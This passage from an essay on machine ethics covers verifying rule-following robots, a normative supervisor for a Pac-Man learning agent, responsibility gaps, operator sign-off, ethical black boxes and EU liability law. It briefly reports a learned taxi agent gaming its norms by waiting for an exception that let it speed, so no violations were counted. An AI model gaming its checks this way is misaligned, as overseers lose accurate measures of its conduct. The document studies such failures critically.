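Software can also follow its rules perfectly and do something absurd. Dennis and Fisher built a simulated smart home that was supposed to evacuate people during a fire. It used a version of the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one. At night, people could not find their way out unless the house turned on the lights. The designers had given the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. The total was positive, but the system did not carry out the evacuation because the lights counted as a bad means to a good result.

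Dennis and Fisher use this example to argue that approval by users and experts isn't enough. Each line of the model looked sensible, and most people would have missed how the lines combined. Testing the specific requirement that the house should always evacuate in a fire, day or night, exposes the mistake. The researchers could not agree on a satisfactory repair at first, but they now favour treating the electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on, so that it is no longer part of the means of escape.

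Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether they built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the Andersons' comparison of GenEth with ethicists as validation. A care robot needs both, because its software can misapply a rule that ethicists agree with.

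### Supervising a player that has learned to win

Proofs are hardest to obtain for robots that learn their behaviour. One response is to leave the learned part unchanged and check its choices. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, does this in the video game Pac-Man, using defeasible deontic logic. Waldner and colleagues later used the same logic for their robot arm.

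Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets while avoiding ghosts. After he eats a special pellet, he can also eat the ghosts for 200 points each, but the researchers forbade this. Before each move, the supervisor removes the options that could break the norm, and the trained player picks the best of the rest. If every option breaks a norm, the supervisor picks the least bad one by counting the norms each would satisfy and violate.

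The researchers tested one player that had learned to hunt ghosts and another that had learned to avoid them. They ran 100 games under each condition:

| Player and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter, no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hunter, all ghosts forbidden | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hunter, blue ghosts forbidden | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
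| Hunter, blue ghosts and risky places forbidden | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Avoider, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Avoider, all ghosts forbidden | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts the hunter ate in 100 games from about 170 to none. But the avoider still ate about three ghosts under the same ban, so the hunter's result does not mean that violations were impossible. A run of 100 games without a violation is compatible with violations in up to 3% of games.

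The supervisor's logs were arguably more useful than the totals. They showed that ghosts sometimes trapped Pac-Man so that he could not avoid eating one. He could also eat the special pellet and a ghost in the same move, and the ban did not apply because the ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked. The team identified four places where violations could occur and added a norm to keep him away from them. Violations fell from about one in 100 games to none. That drop could easily be chance, but the new norm addressed a specific cause.

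This kind of test is more informative when several teams use it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with different reasoning software and compared the two versions over 1,000 games. However, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that research teams rarely shared test settings and generally used a weak comparison, testing their systems against ones that had no ethics.

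Counting violations can also miss a bad strategy. Alcaraz's taxi (2026) learned to wait until evening, when an exception let it speed, so no violations were counted. The strongest recent tests measure more than violations. Waldner and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of their robot arm with perfect position data to measure how much perception contributed to its failures, and Chang and colleagues (2026) compared what models identified as dangerous with what they did. Both used simulation. Field evidence is even scarcer. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, wrote that no robots with explicit ethical reasoning were in real-world use.

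### Testing a robot that follows precedents

A robot that follows Horty's reason model should be unusually easy to verify. Twenty factors give about a million possible situations, and a computer could check the robot's verdict in every one. This would show only that the robot follows its precedents.

Suppose the staff of a care home often run late on their evening round, and each tells the robot to enter bedrooms without waiting for an answer. These decisions all give running late more weight than the lack of an answer, so the case base is consistent. The robot would pass every consistency check, but it would still walk in on residents who were getting undressed.

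A convincing test would therefore need judges who did not supply the precedents, including residents. The judges would decide several hundred new situations without seeing the robot's verdicts, and researchers would count how often their decisions contradicted a verdict that the precedents forced. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of forced verdicts are wrong, researchers would need about 300 of them with no errors. They should report the residents' answers separately, because an average could hide residents' objections to intrusions that staff approve of. They should also measure how often the judges disagree, since no robot could satisfy all of them when they do.

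The share of ordinary situations that the precedents settle matters just as much. If they settle only 5%, the robot's behaviour depends mostly on its defaults, and even a perfect score on the forced verdicts would be a poor guide to what living with it is like. Testing stored rules, and a language model that reads the past cases, on the same situations would show whether binding precedents justify the effort they take.

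The researchers would then move to a physical robot and record both the factors actually present and those the robot detected. They should repeat each situation with small changes in timing. If the robot's software detects a groan at one moment and not the next, its verdict may keep changing, and the robot could go back and forth in the doorway, much as Winfield's robot did between its two rescues.

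Finally, they should deliberately add a few bad precedents and measure how long the staff take to find them. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system whose ethics adapt to its users could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any conflict. A precedent-based robot could run this check whenever someone adds a decision, using the situations the judges have already decided. A carer who told it to skip the knock because the round was late would see a list of the other bedrooms it would enter without knocking, and could withdraw the decision before it took effect.

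## Who answers for harm done by a constrained robot

Suppose the care home's robot passes these tests, and a year later a resident breaks her hip in her bedroom. The robot hears a thud but stays in the corridor because nobody has invited it in, and a carer finds her four hours later. Her family wants to know who is responsible. Explicit constraints might make that easier to establish, since somebody wrote the rule that kept the robot outside and somebody approved it. But the rule also gives everyone an excuse. The manufacturer can say the home chose the rule, the home can say it used the manufacturer's template, and the carer can say she was relying on the robot.

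### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines can do harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person using it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
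3. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its manufacturer nor its user can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for the harm that results.

One of Matthias's examples is an imaginary version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, which discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, so it would have to change its moral practice and its laws.

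In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers could not control its choice and may have warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't control its choice either. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but are too young to be responsible for them.

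He holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, because the enemy is owed at least that much respect. This is close to the argument from dignity, and it led him to conclude that armies should not use such weapons at all.

### Whether the gap exists

People often answer for things they don't fully control. A dog owner can't predict everything her dog will do, but she is still to blame if she lets it off the lead in a playground and it bites someone. A company that sells a galloping robot for homes with toddlers makes a similar choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

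He also argues that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of elevators work well does not guarantee that any particular one will. That is true, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. If a company expects one robot in a thousand to injure somebody and sells 10,000 of them, it should expect about ten injuries, even though it can't predict who will be hurt.

The third step applies only to some constrained robots. Arkin's constraints stay fixed during a mission, and Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct rules stored as symbols. By his account, then, there is no responsibility gap for the rule that kept the care robot in the corridor. There may still be one for the neural network that decides whether a thud was a fall, because nobody can read what the network has learned. A robot that follows precedents does change while in use, but each change is a readable entry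 that can be traced to a person. Learning creates a responsibility gap only when people cannot inspect what the machine has learned.

Sparrow's argument applies only to robots that act for reasons of their own, such as revenge for other robots destroyed in battle. Sparrow accepts that the commander may be responsible if a weapon is merely unpredictable, as with an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. A drone with an ethical governor seems much closer to the shell. Shells usually land somewhere near the target, while a drone that misidentifies vehicles might attack anything in its area. A defender of Sparrow could cite this difference, but it is a reason to call the commander reckless. Most people would also blame a commander who sends children into battle for what the children do there.

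The legal version of the argument is harder to answer. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if she knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A robot has no criminal intent, so it arguably commits no crime for her to prevent. Programmers usually escape liability too, because they neither intended nor foresaw the attack.

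Legislatures could fill this gap by making it an offence to launch a weapon without good reason to expect it to comply with the laws of war. The commander would then answer for a decision she did control, which avoids most of the unfairness that worried Sparrow. A prosecutor would need evidence of what she knew about the weapon when she launched it.

### What the operator signs

Arkin's responsibility advisor would provide some of that evidence. In their reply to Sparrow, Arkin and colleagues argue that an army can assign responsibility by having people accept it explicitly before each mission. The operator goes through five steps:

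1. She enters her name, military ID number and the date of her last training, and the program checks them.
2. She selects a mission that a superior has already authorised.
3. She reads and accepts each obligation to use force. After each one, the program shows her related cases from the news and the laws that applied.
4. She does the same for any prohibition that has changed since her training.
5. She types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

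One person can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason, but overriding a prohibition during a mission requires coded approval from two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior. The program lists every prohibition that the attack would break, and the operator has to acknowledge each one. It then logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. From that point, Arkin and colleagues no longer regard the robot as autonomous, and the people who overrode it take full responsibility. Arkin and colleagues add that it might be wiser to leave out the override, so that the robot could err only by holding its fire.

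Changing the stored laws of war also requires two keys, because deleting the ban on attacking hospitals would affect every later mission, while an override affects one attack. The second key prevents one officer from making such a change alone, though it offers less protection if both officers are under the same pressure to win a battle.

The override's design is flawed because it reverses whatever the governor decides. Suppose the operator uses it to stop an attack that the governor has approved. A school bus then arrives, and the governor withdraws its approval. If the override is still on, it turns this refusal into permission to fire, unless another check intervenes. A stop command should prevent firing whatever the governor decides.

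The advisor's log would prove that a particular person saw and accepted certain explanations on a certain day. This would be useful against a commander who later denied knowing that her orders allowed attacks near apartment buildings. It would be weak evidence that she understood the explanations, since people often accept software licences without understanding them. The explanations also need not include how often the robot misidentifies a target.

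In Arkin and colleagues' published test, an experimenter posed as a new user, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in two scenarios. This does not show whether a real operator would understand what the robot will do, and the researchers were still investigating whether the advice changed anyone's decisions. A better check of understanding would be to show the operator ten situations before the mission and ask what the robot would do in each. If she got several wrong, the army should not treat her signature as informed.

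The signature could also direct blame at the wrong person. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that it wasn't looking at an active school bus could easily be blamed in this way. Arkin's design is fairer in principle because it also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them for the machine. The log should name these people as well as the operator.

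### What each constraint leaves for an investigator

What an investigator could learn about the resident's broken hip depends on the kind of constraint that kept the robot in the corridor:

| Constraint | What the investigator could find | Who would have to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | The rule that applied, the facts that triggered it, and the lack of an exception for falls | Whoever wrote and approved the rule |
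| Learned principle | The clause that ranked waiting above entering, and the cases behind it | Whoever judged the cases, scored the actions or decided there were enough cases |
| Precedent | An earlier decision to stay out, and the reason given | The carer who made it, and whoever allowed it to bind the robot |
| Language model | The prompt and the model's written explanation | Unclear from the explanation alone |

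A stored rule is the easiest to investigate. With a learned principle, the ethicists may have judged every case correctly and still produced a clause that fails in the case where harm occurred. The fault would then lie with whoever decided that the ethicists had judged enough cases.

A precedent identifies a person most directly, but she may be one of the lowest-paid people in the building. She may once have told the robot to stay out because the resident was asleep, without knowing that the robot would still be following that instruction months later. Blaming her would be fair only if someone had explained to her that it would.

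Since a language model's explanation may be unreliable, investigators could run the model again on the same images and text with one thing changed. If the model usually sends the robot in when they delete the privacy rule, but rarely when they leave it in, the rule probably kept the robot out. They can run this test only if someone has kept the exact version of the model, the full prompt and the original sensor data.

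### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the need for one with an imaginary accident in which a grandmother has collapsed and the robot that should have called for help is wandering around. Without a recorder, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot failed, and the manufacturer might not know.

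*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor. An investigator could then follow the robot's reasoning just before an accident. A log of the planner's decisions would show only part of that reasoning.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a draft standard for the box. Each entry has a date and time and can include sensor readings, commands to the motors, sound, camera images, and the robot's decision with its reason. Data can flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. The box must also store the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, so the family has someone to contact first.

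The draft has some weaknesses that matter for assigning responsibility. It makes the decision, its reason and all the sensor readings optional, so a box could comply while recording little more than the time. New entries also overwrite the oldest ones when the memory is full. A robot that wrote one entry a second and had room for 100,000 would keep about 28 hours of entries, so those from a fall on Friday evening could be gone by Sunday. Each entry has a checksum to reveal errors, but the checksum is not cryptographic, and someone who altered an entry could calculate a new one to match. Winfield and colleagues published the draft to invite comments, and later versions could fix these weaknesses.

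Recording sound and images in a bedroom is also an intrusion, and a rule against entering the room is supposed to prevent intrusions. The home could encrypt the recordings and allow access only after an accident.

In aviation, accident investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims, partly so that staff will speak openly. This helps prevent further accidents, but a family seeking compensation also needs evidence. One compromise for robots would be to give the raw recordings to both the safety investigators and the court, and keep only the staff interviews confidential.

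### Who may set the constraints

Legislatures have the best claim to set limits that protect strangers, since a pedestrian never agreed to the settings of a passing driverless car. Manufacturers know what their robots can detect, but they benefit from rules that shift liability to the customer. Ethicists are practised at noticing inconsistent judgements, but they are not elected.

A common objection to letting anyone build moral rules into machines is that people disagree about ethics. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that people already broadly agree on the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics, which cover the two fields where researchers have made the most progress. This agreement supports using those rules as a minimum, but it doesn't settle how many civilian deaths a military target would justify or how long a robot should wait outside a bathroom.

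A reasonable principle is that people may add protections for others but may remove only their own. A resident could let the robot enter without knocking, but a carer running late could not give that permission for her. A commander could forbid more kinds of attack than the laws of war do, but not fewer. Parents are an exception because they decide for their children, though they have no right to tell a robot to ignore a visiting child's allergy. When parents disagree, a log can show which parent made each decision but not which had the final say.

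Someone should check that a resident who gives up one of her own protections understands the risk. Whoever changes a constraint should also answer for the change, which is possible only if the robot records who made it.

### European law on civilian robots

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to robots already in use by then. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) still gave that deadline in October.

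The directive makes companies liable when defective products harm people, even if they were not at fault. This avoids much of Matthias's problem, because the injured child's parents would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the gallop. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes that the rules cover software and AI and extend liability to updates.

According to the legal publisher Chambers, the injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to hand over a robot's log, but less reason to create a detailed one.

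The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but an invasion of privacy does not by itself count as damage. If the robot stays in the corridor while a resident lies injured, the manufacturer may have to pay. If it walks in while she is undressing, she would need to rely on another law, such as data protection law. A manufacturer worried mainly about this directive would therefore make its robots too willing to enter bedrooms. It is also unclear whether courts will treat a robot that obeys a bad precedent as defective, or decide that the fault arose after the sale and lay with the care home.

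The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that machines must meet before sale. According to IBF Solutions, a correction postponed its start date by six days to 20 January 2027. In January 2026, industry groups asked for a delay to its cybersecurity provisions, in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August, still gives 20 January as the start date.

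Further requirements for AI in machines will take longer. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves them from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the details. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions the Commission must carry over, including duties to keep automatic logs and report serious incidents.

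The Machinery Regulation already requires autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve to record their safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for a year, but only to show the authorities that the machine complies. An injured person normally has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted the log by the time the person's lawyer asks for it.

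Claims against a care home that used its robot carelessly mostly depend on each country's negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The dispute also concerns harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects such harm to recent incidents involving AI agents.

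### Records and duties that would close the gap

For civilian robots, most of what is missing is fairly ordinary record-keeping. Each constraint should carry the names of the people who wrote and approved it, with the date and version. The robot should record the facts it relied on, the constraint it applied and the action it took. Someone other than the manufacturer should keep a copy of these records for at least as long as an injured person can sue.

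The manufacturer should pay for harm caused by the machine, and the care home should pay for harm caused by constraints the care home added. Compulsory insurance would compensate the resident while the two argued over who was liable. Armies would need similar records, an investigator from outside the chain of command, and a law making it an offence to launch a weapon without good grounds. Secrecy would make these measures harder to enforce.

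Even then, harm can occur when everybody has done their job well. The care home's rule might have a sensible exception for falls, and the robot might have passed thousands of tests before it mistook one fall for a dropped book. The insurer would pay, and nobody would be to blame. Matthias notes that society already treats some accidents this way and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. That seems acceptable for a broken hip.

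When a robot kills a soldier who was trying to surrender, Sparrow thinks the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. From a good log, they could learn which facts the robot got wrong and which commander launched it. But if the commander had checked the weapon carefully and had good grounds to trust it, punishing her would be unfair, and Sparrow's objection would still apply to that death.
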